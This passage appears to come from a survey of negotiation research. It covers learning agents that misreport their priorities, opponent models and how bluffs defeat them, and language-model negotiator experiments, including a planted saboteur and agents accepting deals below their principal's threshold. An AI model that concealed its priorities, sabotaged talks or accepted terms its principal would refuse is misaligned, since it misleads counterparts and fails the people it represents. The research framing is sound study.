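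The player does not know in advance which weights will work. Every 500 plays, an outer learning algorithm picks one of three sets: the true weights, the false weights in the table, or equal weights on all four entries. An inner algorithm then learns which actions do best under the chosen set. After the 500 plays, the outer algorithm scores the results using the true weights and becomes more likely to pick sets that scored well. The player needs to know its own true weights and observe its payoff vectors, but it does not need to know the opponent's utility function.

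Asadollahi and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times, for 10,000 plays each. When both sides used an ordinary learning algorithm with their true weights, 53% of runs ended with both choosing Bach and 47% with both choosing Stravinsky. When the player could change the weights it acted on, 82% ended with both choosing Bach, 9% ended with both choosing Stravinsky, and the remaining 9% settled on neither.

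The gain in utility is smaller than one might expect from these percentages. If every run is valued at its final outcome, the player's average utility rises from about 1.08 to at least 1.22, while the opponent's falls from about 1.04 to at most 0.83. The method also needs an opponent that adapts. Asadollahi and colleagues point out that it cannot be expected to help against a worst-case opponent, one that chooses its replies to cancel any benefit.

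They did not test two such players against each other, but the table suggests that both could get 0. If the opponent treated everything the player wants as something to minimize, it would always choose S, while the player would always choose B. Two parties that misreport their priorities to a mediator can harm each other in much the same way.

Asadollahi and colleagues prove that, over time, the outer algorithm does almost as well as the best fixed mixture of the three sets of weights would have done on the recorded results. This comparison does not account for how the opponent would have behaved if the player had used other weights from the start, so the evidence that the method can steer an opponent comes from the simulation.

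A capable learner's behaviour therefore need not reveal its real priorities. Someone who inferred the player's weights from its choices could conclude that it dislikes the last two objectives, when it is indifferent to them. This can happen even if nobody designed the player to deceive, because the outer algorithm favours whichever weights score well. A pump buyer's delegate could similarly learn to hold out for a long warranty that its principal hardly values, if suppliers tended to respond by offering faster delivery. A supplier that assumed the buyer valued the warranty might concede on it and gain little goodwill. A supplier's delegate that only predicted the buyer's next move would be harder to mislead, since it would make no assumption about why the buyer was holding out.

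## Methods and tournaments for inferring hidden priorities

A delegate has to estimate the other side's weights to predict what that side would accept on a term nobody has discussed yet. It also needs to know its own principal's weights. The two tasks involve similar mathematics but different evidence. A purchasing manager wants her delegate to understand her, so the delegate can ask her questions and believe the answers, though each question takes up her time. A supplier may gain if the buyer's delegate misjudges its priorities, so the supplier's offers and statements may be bluffs.

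### How much a choice reveals

Suppose a party with linear utility and weights (w, 1 − w) picks (4, 0) from a list that also contains (2, 2) and (0, 4). The three options are worth 4w, 2 and 4 − 4w to it, so the choice shows only that w is at least 1/2. Parties with w = 0.55 and w = 1 would both pick (4, 0) every time, so seeing the same choice a hundred times doesn't narrow the range further.

A different list would help. A party that prefers (4, 0) to (3, 3) must have a weight w of at least 3/4. Comparing (4, 0) with (c, c) shows whether w is above or below c/4, so a questioner who picks c well can halve the range of possible weights with each question. Five answers narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts a piece off it.

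This works only if utility is linear. A pump buyer whose production line stops after 14 days will turn down any discount for delivery in 15 days. A delegate that assumes linear utility would conclude that this buyer puts nearly all its weight on delivery and should therefore pay a lot to get the pumps in 5 days instead of 10, when the buyer would actually pay nothing extra for that.

A delegate also can't learn from choices how strongly one party feels compared with another, which it would need to know to maximise the parties' total utility. Doubling all of a party's utilities wouldn't change its choices, even among gambles.

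### Inferring utilities from play

In a game, a player's best action depends on what the others do, so an observer has to interpret everyone's actions together. Inverse game theory studies how to do this. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) showed how to efficiently compute utilities consistent with an observed correlated equilibrium in many games with a compact description. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) uses the term *inverse Nash equilibrium* for payoff functions that make the observed strategies a Nash equilibrium.

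If every outcome is worth zero to every player, any behaviour is an equilibrium, so all-zero utilities always fit the observed actions but reveal nothing about the players' priorities. Researchers therefore need to restrict the possible utilities. For example, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) assumes that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, and looks for the weights that fit the observed actions. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 rules out the all-zero solution.

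An observer can use the commuters' thresholds from earlier in reverse. If they share a taxi in equilibrium, each puts a weight of at most 0.8 on cost, which rules out very little. An equilibrium in which both randomise reveals far more. Each must then be indifferent between taxi and train, and if the other takes the taxi with probability r, that is true only at

w = 20 / (35 − 10r).

Each commuter's behaviour reveals the other's priorities. For example, an observer who sees the first commuter take the taxi 9 times in 14 can work out that the second has a weight of 0.7.

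Real players make mistakes, so there may be no weights that explain all their choices. Suppose a commuter takes the train on a day when the other takes a taxi, and a taxi on a day when the other takes the train. The first choice requires a weight of at least 0.8 and the second a weight of at most 4/7, so no single weight explains both. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) look instead for the utilities that minimise what players could have gained by acting differently. In the commuter example, the best fit is a weight of 4/7, under which the commuter could have gained a total of 5.7 by choosing differently. In a simulated market of competing firms with noisy and inconsistent data, this method remained accurate while earlier ones produced degenerate estimates.

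*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. It proves that an observer can learn the second player's utilities more efficiently if that player is not perfectly rational, and chooses better actions more often but not always. For example, suppose a player picks between (4, 0) and (0, 4) with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each option's utility. A player who puts weight w = 0.6 on the first objective picks (4, 0) 69% of the time, and one with w = 0.9 picks it 96% of the time, so an observer can tell them apart by how often they pick it. If they were perfectly rational, both would always pick (4, 0), and the observer could not distinguish them. The observer does need to know, or estimate, how error-prone the player is.

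An observer can also intervene to learn the agents' priorities. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) drops the assumption that the agents are in equilibrium and gives an algorithm that learns their utilities by paying them and sending them signals as they play. For example, if one commuter always takes the train, the smallest taxi subsidy that persuades the other to switch from the train is 6.4 at a weight of 0.7 and 12.8 at a weight of 0.9. A firm usually cannot pay a supplier to reveal its weights, but a discount offered in return for faster delivery serves a similar purpose.

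### When to ask the principal another question

A delegate can show its principal a set of outcomes and ask which she likes best. Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) compared asking people to choose between two outcomes, rank several, or sort them into groups. Ranking and sorting worked better than choosing between two, and people liked ranking most. Ranking is also efficient, since ordering five outcomes settles ten pairwise comparisons.

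Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, treat each question as something the delegate buys with its principal's time. It should ask only if the expected improvement in the outcome is worth more than the bother. That improvement is

value of a question = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now.

Suppose a delegate must choose (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4), and considers every w from 0 to 1 equally likely. Without asking, it expects a utility of 2 from any of them. If it asks whether the principal prefers (4, 0) or (0, 4) and chooses accordingly, it expects 3, so the question is worth 1. If she prefers (4, 0), asking whether w is above 3/4 would halve the remaining uncertainty but be worth nothing, because (4, 0) is the best option for every w above 1/2.

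If (3, 3) replaces (2, 2), the original question becomes worthless on its own, because (3, 3) is worth 3 whatever the weights are and her favourite extreme also averages 3. Asking her to compare (4, 0) with (3, 3) is worth 0.125, because there is a 1/4 chance that she prefers (4, 0), which then averages 3.5. If each question reduces her payoff by the equivalent of 0.2, the delegate should choose (3, 3) without asking about her weights.

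In a negotiation, the other side also has to agree. If there is only a 40% chance that the supplier would accept (4, 0), and (3, 3) is still available after a refusal, the value of the question falls from 0.125 to 0.05. A delegate should therefore estimate what the supplier might accept before taking up more of its principal's time.

### Counting what an opponent changes

The delegate learns about the supplier mainly from the supplier's offers. The simplest method, a frequency model, assumes that a party rarely changes its position on an issue it cares about and offers its preferred values more often than others.

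The pump supplier from the earlier example gives price a weight of 0.7, delivery 0.1 and warranty 0.2. It makes the ten offers below. The last column, which the buyer's delegate cannot see, gives each offer's utility to the supplier on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Supplier's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 30 days | 1 year | 1.00 |
| 2 | $100,000 | 20 days | 1 year | 0.95 |
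| 3 | $100,000 | 10 days | 1 year | 0.90 |
| 4 | $100,000 | 30 days | 2 years | 0.90 |
| 5 | $100,000 | 20 days | 2 years | 0.85 |
| 6 | $100,000 | 10 days | 2 years | 0.80 |
| 7 | $100,000 | 30 days | 3 years | 0.80 |
| 8 | $95,000 | 30 days | 1 year | 0.79 |
| 9 | $95,000 | 30 days | 2 years | 0.69 |
| 10 | $95,000 | 30 days | 3 years | 0.59 |

Over the nine steps from one offer to the next, the price stays the same in eight, the warranty in four and the delivery time in three. Dividing each count by their sum, 15, gives estimated weights of 0.53 on price, 0.27 on warranty and 0.20 on delivery. The order is correct, but the estimate understates the weight on price.

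The delegate then counts how often each value appears. The supplier offers $100,000 seven times and 30-day delivery six times, and it does prefer these values. But it offers one-year and two-year warranties four times each, so the delegate would wrongly infer from the counts that the supplier likes them equally.

Real programs use many variations of this method. Bagga and colleagues' opponent model compares separate windows of offers instead of single steps, which indicates how the opponent's position shifts over time. The basic method is still in use. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating agent that estimates its opponent's preferences by frequency and updates the estimate after every offer.

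### Weighing candidate priorities

Bayesian models start with a list of utility functions that the opponent might have, and make each one more or less probable as offers arrive. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, list every possible ranking of the issues. They then turn each ranking into weights,

wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1)),

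where n is the number of issues and rᵢ is n for the most important one and 1 for the least. With three issues, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and there are six ways to assign them. The full model also considers several shapes for the opponent's preferences on each issue, such as "the longer the better". To keep the example short, suppose the buyer's delegate already knows how the supplier scores each price, delivery time and warranty.

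An offer says nothing about weights unless the delegate has some idea of how good it is for the opponent. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore assume that the opponent starts with its favourite contract and concedes at a steady rate, so that the offer at time t is worth about

u′ = 1 − 0.05t

to it, counting the first offer as t = 0. The probability of seeing offer b under candidate h is then proportional to

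exp(−(u(b | h) − u′)² / 2σ²),

where u(b | h) is what b would be worth to the opponent if h were true, and σ expresses how much the opponent may stray from the assumed pattern. The delegate multiplies each candidate's current probability by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The supplier's first offer is worth 1 under all six rankings, so their probabilities stay at 1/6. Its second offer cuts the delivery time from 30 to 20 days. That offer would be worth 0.92 to a supplier that ranks delivery last, 0.83 to one that ranks it second and 0.75 to one that ranks it first. The assumed pattern predicts 0.95, so with σ = 0.15, the probability that delivery ranks first falls from 33% to 19%. After all ten offers, the correct ranking of price, warranty and delivery has a probability of 90%, but the average estimated weight on price is only 0.49 because no candidate ranking gives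 any issue more than 0.5.

Hindriks and Tykhonov argue that the ranking is usually enough for a delegate to propose a good trade. The number of candidates is a bigger problem, since ten issues with five possible shapes each give about 35 trillion combinations of rankings and shapes. Their faster version estimates each weight and each shape separately, using the current best estimates of the others.

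One test used a service contract with four issues and 810,000 possible outcomes. The agent that learned its opponent's weights reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to its opponent. An agent that made trades by looking for offers similar to the opponent's, without learning its weights, got 0.78 and left its opponent with 0.77. An agent that conceded on every issue got 0.64, and its opponent got 0.56. On a harder problem with ten issues, the faster version of the learning agent still got the best deal, but it made some large missteps, offering contracts that were worse for both sides than earlier ones.

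### How a bluff defeats each model

A supplier can mislead the frequency model by alternating its price between $100,000 and $99,900 and insisting on delivery in 30 days. If it varies the warranty as before, the estimated weights become 0 on price, 0.69 on delivery and 0.31 on warranty. The supplier then appears not to care about price, and the bluff costs it at most $100. If the model ignored small changes, the supplier would have to offer larger price cuts, which the buyer might accept.

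The Bayesian model is vulnerable to an opponent that doesn't concede at the assumed rate. Suppose the supplier makes its usual first offer, then changes only the delivery time, to 10 days, and keeps repeating that offer. It still keeps 0.9 of its maximum utility. But the model assumes that the supplier's utility falls steadily with each offer, and the only concession it can attribute this to is delivery. By the 20th offer, the model assigns a probability above 99.99% to delivery being the supplier's top priority, when it is actually the lowest. The buyer may then concede far too much in return for fast delivery, believing that the supplier gave up half of its utility to offer it.

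In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita try to make the Bayesian method work against more kinds of opponents by assuming less about how they concede. A buyer can also guard against bluffing by letting the supplier choose from several contracts that the buyer is ready to sign. A supplier that picks a contract to support its bluff is then bound by that contract.

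A learning agent can also arrive at such bluffs by itself, as in the concert simulations.

### What the negotiating-agent competition shows

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC, 2026) has run every year since 2010. Researchers submit programs that bargain with one another over several issues by exchanging offers until they agree, walk away or run out of time. In the main competition, each program knows the possible contracts and its own utility function, but not its opponent's.

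Some of the best programs in the early years had no opponent model, which raised doubts about the value of such models. But a program's rank is weak evidence about its opponent model, because rank also depends on how the program makes offers and when it accepts them. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues therefore extracted the models from competition programs and put them into the same four bidding strategies. When several offers were equally good for the agent, it used the model to pick the one that seemed best for the opponent. The agents played 17,920 matches against eight opponents in seven scenarios, each with between 27 and 188,160 possible contracts.

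The table shows the agents' average utility. In one version, they had three minutes to reach a deal. In the other, only the number of rounds was limited, so a slow model had no disadvantage.

| Opponent model | Three minutes | Limited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the opponent's utility | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| Frequency model from HardHeaded | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Bayesian model from IAMhaggler | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
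| Frequency model from Smith | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Faster version of Hindriks and Tykhonov's model | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

Even perfect knowledge raised utility by only about 2%, and the best frequency model captured 84% of that gain in the timed matches. Hindriks and Tykhonov's model did worse than no model when time was short, partly because it was slow. Agents using it completed about 4,800 rounds per negotiation, compared with about 7,400 for agents without a model. With unlimited time to compute, it did better than no model but still worse than the frequency models.

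The gains behind these averages varied widely by scenario and opponent. In three small scenarios, using a model made no significant difference, while in the largest one perfect knowledge added 0.041. Models helped most against some of the opponents that conceded least. Against a program that made random offers, the HardHeaded frequency model gained 0.039, while both Bayesian models did slightly worse than no model because the offers did not follow the concession pattern those two models assumed.

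Baarslag and colleagues judged the models by the deals they led to, not by comparing the estimated utility functions with the true ones. Judging by those deals, the best estimates seem to have been good enough for negotiation. The average distance from a deal to the nearest efficient one was 0.0059 without a model, 0.0017 with the HardHeaded model and 0.0007 with perfect knowledge. But the opponents were not trying to mislead anyone about their priorities.

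In 2026, misleading the opponent became the goal. The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) required each program to submit an estimate of its opponent's utility function. The organisers compared how the estimate and the true function rank the possible contracts, using a measure called Kendall's correlation, d, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They then rescaled it to τ = (1 + d)/2. If there are no ties, τ is the share of all pairs of contracts that the program ranks in the right order. Program A's score against program B was

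score = advantage + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B)),

where the advantage is how much A gained over having no deal, as a share of the most it could have gained.

A program that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, against an opponent that guesses and gets 50%, receives 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 of the extra point. Perfect accuracy would raise this only to 0.67. Hiding its preferences can only reduce the opponent to guessing, so to get more than 0.67 the program has to make misleading offers that push the opponent's accuracy below 50%, while still ending up with a good deal.

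In the 2025 league, RUFL from Rutgers University and SAC Agent from the University of Tehran shared first place, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025). In the 2026 league, ChangAgent led the closing leaderboard with 5,154 points, compared with 5,092 for AgentNexus_2.0 and 1,245 for the organisers' default program, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). The leaderboard covers 25,600 negotiations and is separate from the final, whose winners the organisers announced in Bremen on 20 August 2026.

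### How well language models infer priorities from conversation

The programs in these tournaments exchange only offers, but people and language models also talk. A buyer who mentions that its production line is standing idle could reveal more about its priorities to a supplier than ten offers would.

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) uses conversations in which two people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranks the three items, and a package of an item is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on the item's rank. A model reads part of a conversation and must infer one person's ranking. There are six possible rankings, so a random guess is right 17% of the time.

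| Model | Whole ranking correct | Top item correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count model (2022) | 27.7% | 53.0% |
| Language model with 70 billion parameters, given instructions only | 37.3% | 63.0% |
| RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task (2022) | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task | 53.8% | 76.2% |

Training mattered more than size. The largest model did worse than RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters. Even the best model got the ranking wrong almost half the time, though there were only three items and their point values were fixed.

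A delegate also needs to know how far to trust its estimate. Cui and Lin measured this using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a model gives each ranking and the truth (1 for the correct ranking and 0 for the others). Lower is better, and giving all six rankings equal probability scores 0.139. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.194, so a delegate would have done better to treat all the rankings as equally likely than to use the model's probabilities. Cui and Lin obtained these probabilities by asking the model five times and counting its answers, which easily produces extreme values.

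Combining a language model with Bayes' rule gave much better results, with a score of 0.085. The model rates how well the conversation fits each ranking, and a separate program turns the ratings into probabilities. This worked only when the model read the whole conversation each time. When it rated each new remark by itself, the results were worse than a uniform guess.

Cui and Lin then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to both state the same probabilities and negotiate. It scored 0.114, but its stated beliefs had little effect on what it did. Replacing them with the true ranking changed the model's action or offer on only 1.5% of turns, and replacing them with a false ranking changed it on 1.8%. A principal who reads these stated beliefs learns what the model can infer about the other side, but not why the model made its offer.

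In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) tested estimating negotiators' priorities from both their words and their offers. Six agents, all running GPT-4.1, negotiated five issues in building a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The researchers ran each method 500 times and compared the leading agent's estimates of the other five parties' scores with the true scores.

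| Basis of the estimate | Mean squared error | All six agree, if every agent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model using offers and statements | 159 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 estimating the scores directly | 163 | 32% |
| Bayesian model using offers only | 189 | 56% |
| No explicit estimates | – | 37% |

Adding statements to offers made the Bayesian estimates more accurate on average, but offers alone gave the best estimate of the mayor's scores. GPT-4.1's own estimates were nearly as accurate as the combined ones, but agents that used GPT-4.1's estimates agreed less often than agents that made no explicit estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did better because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties, which matters when one unhappy party can prevent full agreement.

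Both studies used models that were no longer the strongest available by the end of 2026, so current models may be more accurate. Even a more accurate model would need a way to judge which parties to believe, and the method of Konishi and colleagues assumes that statements are broadly truthful. It treats the chance that a party says an issue is important as equal to that issue's weight. Suppose the pump buyer's delegate starts with the six rankings equally likely, and the supplier says that delivery is important to it. The probability that delivery ranks first rises from 33% to 50% after the first such statement and to 75% after the third. It rises just as much if the supplier is lying, and the supplier gives up even less by making a false statement than by changing its price by $100. Konishi and colleagues propose giving less weight to the statements of a party whose offers contradict them,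 but this would not detect a supplier that also bluffs in its offers.

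## Experiments with language-model negotiators

Besides inferring the other side's priorities, a delegate has to make offers, judge counteroffers, keep its principal's secrets and decide when to stop. Researchers study these skills together by having language models bargain with one another for assigned payoffs. Each agent's prompt states what every outcome is worth to its principal, so the researchers know all the utility functions even when the agents know only their own. They can calculate the best possible deal and measure how much of its value the agents achieved, how they divided it, and whether either side accepted a deal it should have refused. Doing the same for two real firms would require knowing the exact weight each firm gives its objectives.

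### Bargaining with one hidden fact

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity q and a total payment T. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make. The buyer can resell units at 60 each, but only as many as its customers want. If D is customer demand, the profits are

seller's profit = T − 30q

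buyer's profit = 60 · E[min(D, q)] − T.

Demand averages 80 units in a strong market and 40 in a weak one. The buyer knows which market it is in, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Both know everything else, including how much delay costs each side. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

The best quantity is 80 units in a strong market and 40 in a weak one. If demand follows a bell curve with the experiment's standard deviation of 10, the surplus is about 2,161 in the strong market and 961 in the weak one. A buyer in a strong market has a reason to pretend that demand is weak, because the seller would then expect a smaller surplus and ask for less. But to be convincing, the buyer would have to order only about 40 units, which would reduce the surplus to 1,200.

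Each side in this experiment wants only profit, so the hidden information is about demand rather than how an agent weighs several objectives. The seller also knows the two utility functions that the buyer might have. The experiment therefore tests how well agents bargain with private information, but not whether they can trade off price against delivery time when neither knows the other's priorities.

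Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player makes its best offer or reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs as offers arrive. If the buyer moves first in this equilibrium, its opening offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, a buyer with strong demand accepts at once, and a buyer with weak demand makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Across these cases, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average. Trade is always profitable in this setting, so hidden information need not reduce the total surplus, unlike under the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

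The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu chose a strong, a middle and a weak model from each provider. They report surplus as a percentage of the maximum.

| | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Surplus, ignoring delay | Surplus, counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
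| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The agents almost always agreed, usually on contracts close to the best one, but they took more than twice as many rounds as in equilibrium. One reason is that sellers who moved first offered 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two best quantities. A 60-unit contract yields about 83% of the possible surplus in a strong market and 62% in a weak one, so the parties usually had to keep negotiating. Buyers who moved first instead asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was strong and 41.6 when it was weak, so the seller could infer the strength of demand from the request.

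Delay reduced the agents' surplus by between 21% and 34% of the maximum, depending on how impatient the researchers made each side. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of its remaining profit with every extra round, and some parties had a factor of only 0.4. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting for delay but only 50.8% after, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test, since a round between two programs may take only seconds. Two extra rounds would cost almost nothing for a firm that buys pumps once a quarter, but they would cost more if a manager had to approve each offer.

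### Who gets the surplus

When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then ran 1,440 negotiations between the providers' strongest models. The table combines both experiments and shows the buyer's share.

| | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
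| **Seller: GPT-5.2** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Seller: Gemini-3-Pro** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Seller: Qwen3-Max** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max gave away the most as a seller, whichever model it faced, and got the largest share as a buyer against any given seller. Its 91% in self-play therefore reflects both a tough buyer and a soft seller, and a firm that chose it for purchasing should not assume that it would also sell well. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest buyer in the mixed pairings, where it averaged 67%, but half of those negotiations were against Qwen3-Max, a seller that Qwen3-Max itself faced only in self-play.

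The discount factors affected the buyer's share far more than the choice of model did. Of the variation explained by the experiment's main variables, the discount factors accounted for 90% and the model's strength for 8%. In equilibrium, the buyer gets about 13% when it is much less patient than the seller and 91% when it is much more patient. The language-model buyers got 40% and 71%, which are closer to an equal split.

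A principal can take advantage of this by giving its delegate a discount factor that differs from its true one. When the true factor was 0.9, buyers running GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more on average if their prompts stated 0.7, apparently because they settled sooner. As sellers, all nine models did best on average with the true value. But in the experiment, both sides received the stated factor as fact. A real supplier would have to decide whether to believe it, as it would with a buyer's claims about its weights.

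### What wins a tournament of prompts

Liang and Xu used much the same prompt for every model, whereas Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, kept the model fixed and invited people around the world to compete at writing the prompts. The competition took place online in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, and the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Liang and Xu report a final count of 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. The figures below come from an earlier version of *Advancing AI Negotiations*, with 180,098 negotiations and 278 participants.

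Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers began each prompt by telling the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation and rely on the participant's advice. In the final round, each of the 197 agents negotiated with every other agent twice per exercise, once in each role. There were three exercises. One concerned only the price of a used chair. The other two, an employment contract and a rental contract, covered several issues that the two sides valued differently, so the agents could gain by trading concessions. The researchers ranked the agents on the value they got for themselves, the value both sides got together, the impression they made on the other side, and speed.

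Only 63% to 69% of negotiations in the final round ended in agreement, even though both sides could have gained from a deal. In the chair exercise, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell its chair to a shop for $40. Any price in between would have left both better off, yet 32% of these negotiations failed.

In the exercises with several issues, the agents also differed widely in how many points they and their opponents earned together. How often they closed a deal can explain almost all of this variation. In the rental exercise, the two sides averaged a combined 3,807 points, and a failed negotiation left them with a combined 1,000. Since 63% of negotiations ended in agreement, a completed contract must have been worth about 5,460 points on average. If every contract had been worth exactly that, the agent with the lowest deal rate (39%) would have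 averaged about 2,740 points and the agent with the highest (87%) about 4,880. The actual extremes were 2,708 and 4,891. The employment exercise shows the same pattern. The competition's measure of joint value is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent found trades across issues.

NegoMate was the overall winner, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Its prompt told the model to write a plan before bargaining. The other side was not supposed to see this plan, which covered the model's goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which to walk away. NegoMate earned the most points in the exercises with several issues and made the second-best impression on its opponents.

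Vaccaro and colleagues also had a language model rate each prompt for warmth (friendliness and understanding) and dominance (firmness and self-interest). Warmer agents reached more deals and did better on the main measures, while dominant agents were good at claiming value for themselves. An agent called Therapist 2.0 combined warmth and dominance by building rapport, then using what it learned to get better terms. An agent called The Art of the Deal, which was told to win by ruthless tactics, lost many deals because its opponents walked away.

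These results are correlations, because participants chose their own styles and a warm prompt may also have been better written in other ways. Language models also rated the impression each agent made. In a separate test, such ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of people who had taken part in the negotiations, so the models were a reasonable but imperfect substitute. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude.

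### Private scores and a hidden saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a negotiation with hidden priorities. Five parties, such as a company, a ministry and a local community, negotiate a project with five issues and four options for each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options, a private threshold for the lowest total it should accept, and a rough description of what the others care about. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and a deal passes if four of the five accept it. If none passes within 15 rounds, every party gets its threshold value.

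One of the five parties is a saboteur that secretly wants the talks to fail. The others can't easily identify it, because an honest party with demanding priorities also rejects many deals. The same five parties play 20 different games in a row, and after each game, every agent rates its trust in each of the others from 0 to 1. The agents carry only these ratings into the next game.

The researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times, for a total of 200 games per version. They concentrated on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, and tested three ways of forming the ratings:

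- The model reports good and bad behaviour, and a formula turns these reports into a rating.
- The model scores each party on five fixed measures, such as how often it was the only one to reject a deal.
- The model chooses its own criteria.

The main setting had two ordinary negotiators and two hard bargainers, which hold out for more than their threshold. By the fifth game in this setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. A second setting had three ordinary negotiators and one hard bargainer.

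Identifying the saboteur did little to help the agents reach a deal. The table shows how often games ended in a deal when Grok-4.1-Fast chose its own criteria for trust.

| What the agents received | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust ratings | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Their ratings | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Their ratings and advice on using them | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| Random ratings and the same advice | 46.5% | 55.5% |
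| Ratings fixed at 0.5 and the same advice | 36.5% | 49.0% |

Without advice, none of the three rating methods significantly raised agreement. With advice, Grok's agreement rate rose by 12 percentage points in the first setting and 23 in the second. Random ratings with the same advice gave a smaller increase in the second setting that could be due to chance, so the larger gain depended on the ratings being informative. Giving advised agents the ratings that Grok had formed without advice raised agreement in the second setting by between 16.5 and 30.5 points, depending on the rating method, so the unadvised agents had useful information that they were not using.

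Gemini identified the saboteur more reliably when it chose its own criteria, but its agreement rate was then no higher with ratings and advice than without ratings. When it did not choose the criteria, the rate was 16 points higher with ratings and advice.

Every game contained a deal that met the thresholds of all four honest parties, and they could have passed it without the saboteur. But the saboteur usually voted no, so one honest rejection was enough to block a deal. In the first setting, without trust ratings, Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the proposals that met their own thresholds, and Grok's rejected 81%. They were holding out for better terms, and most of the deals that passed did so in the last few rounds. Some honest agents also assumed that a deal would fail if they expected the saboteur to reject it, although their own votes could have passed it.

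Sarker and colleagues measured whether agents could tell who was obstructing agreement, but not whether they could work out one another's private scores. Agents with a better idea of the others' priorities might have proposed deals that fewer honest parties wanted to hold out against, but the study does not test this.

### Agreements the principal would have refused

Before adding trust ratings, Sarker and colleagues tested six versions of the models. "Reasoning" here means that the model works through the problem at length before it answers. A high agreement rate can be a bad sign, because some agreements may include a party that accepted less than its threshold. The last column shows how many did.

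| Model | Games ending in agreement | Agreements below a party's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |

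GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement most often, but its rate falls to 32%, the lowest of the six, if we count only agreements in which every party respected its threshold.

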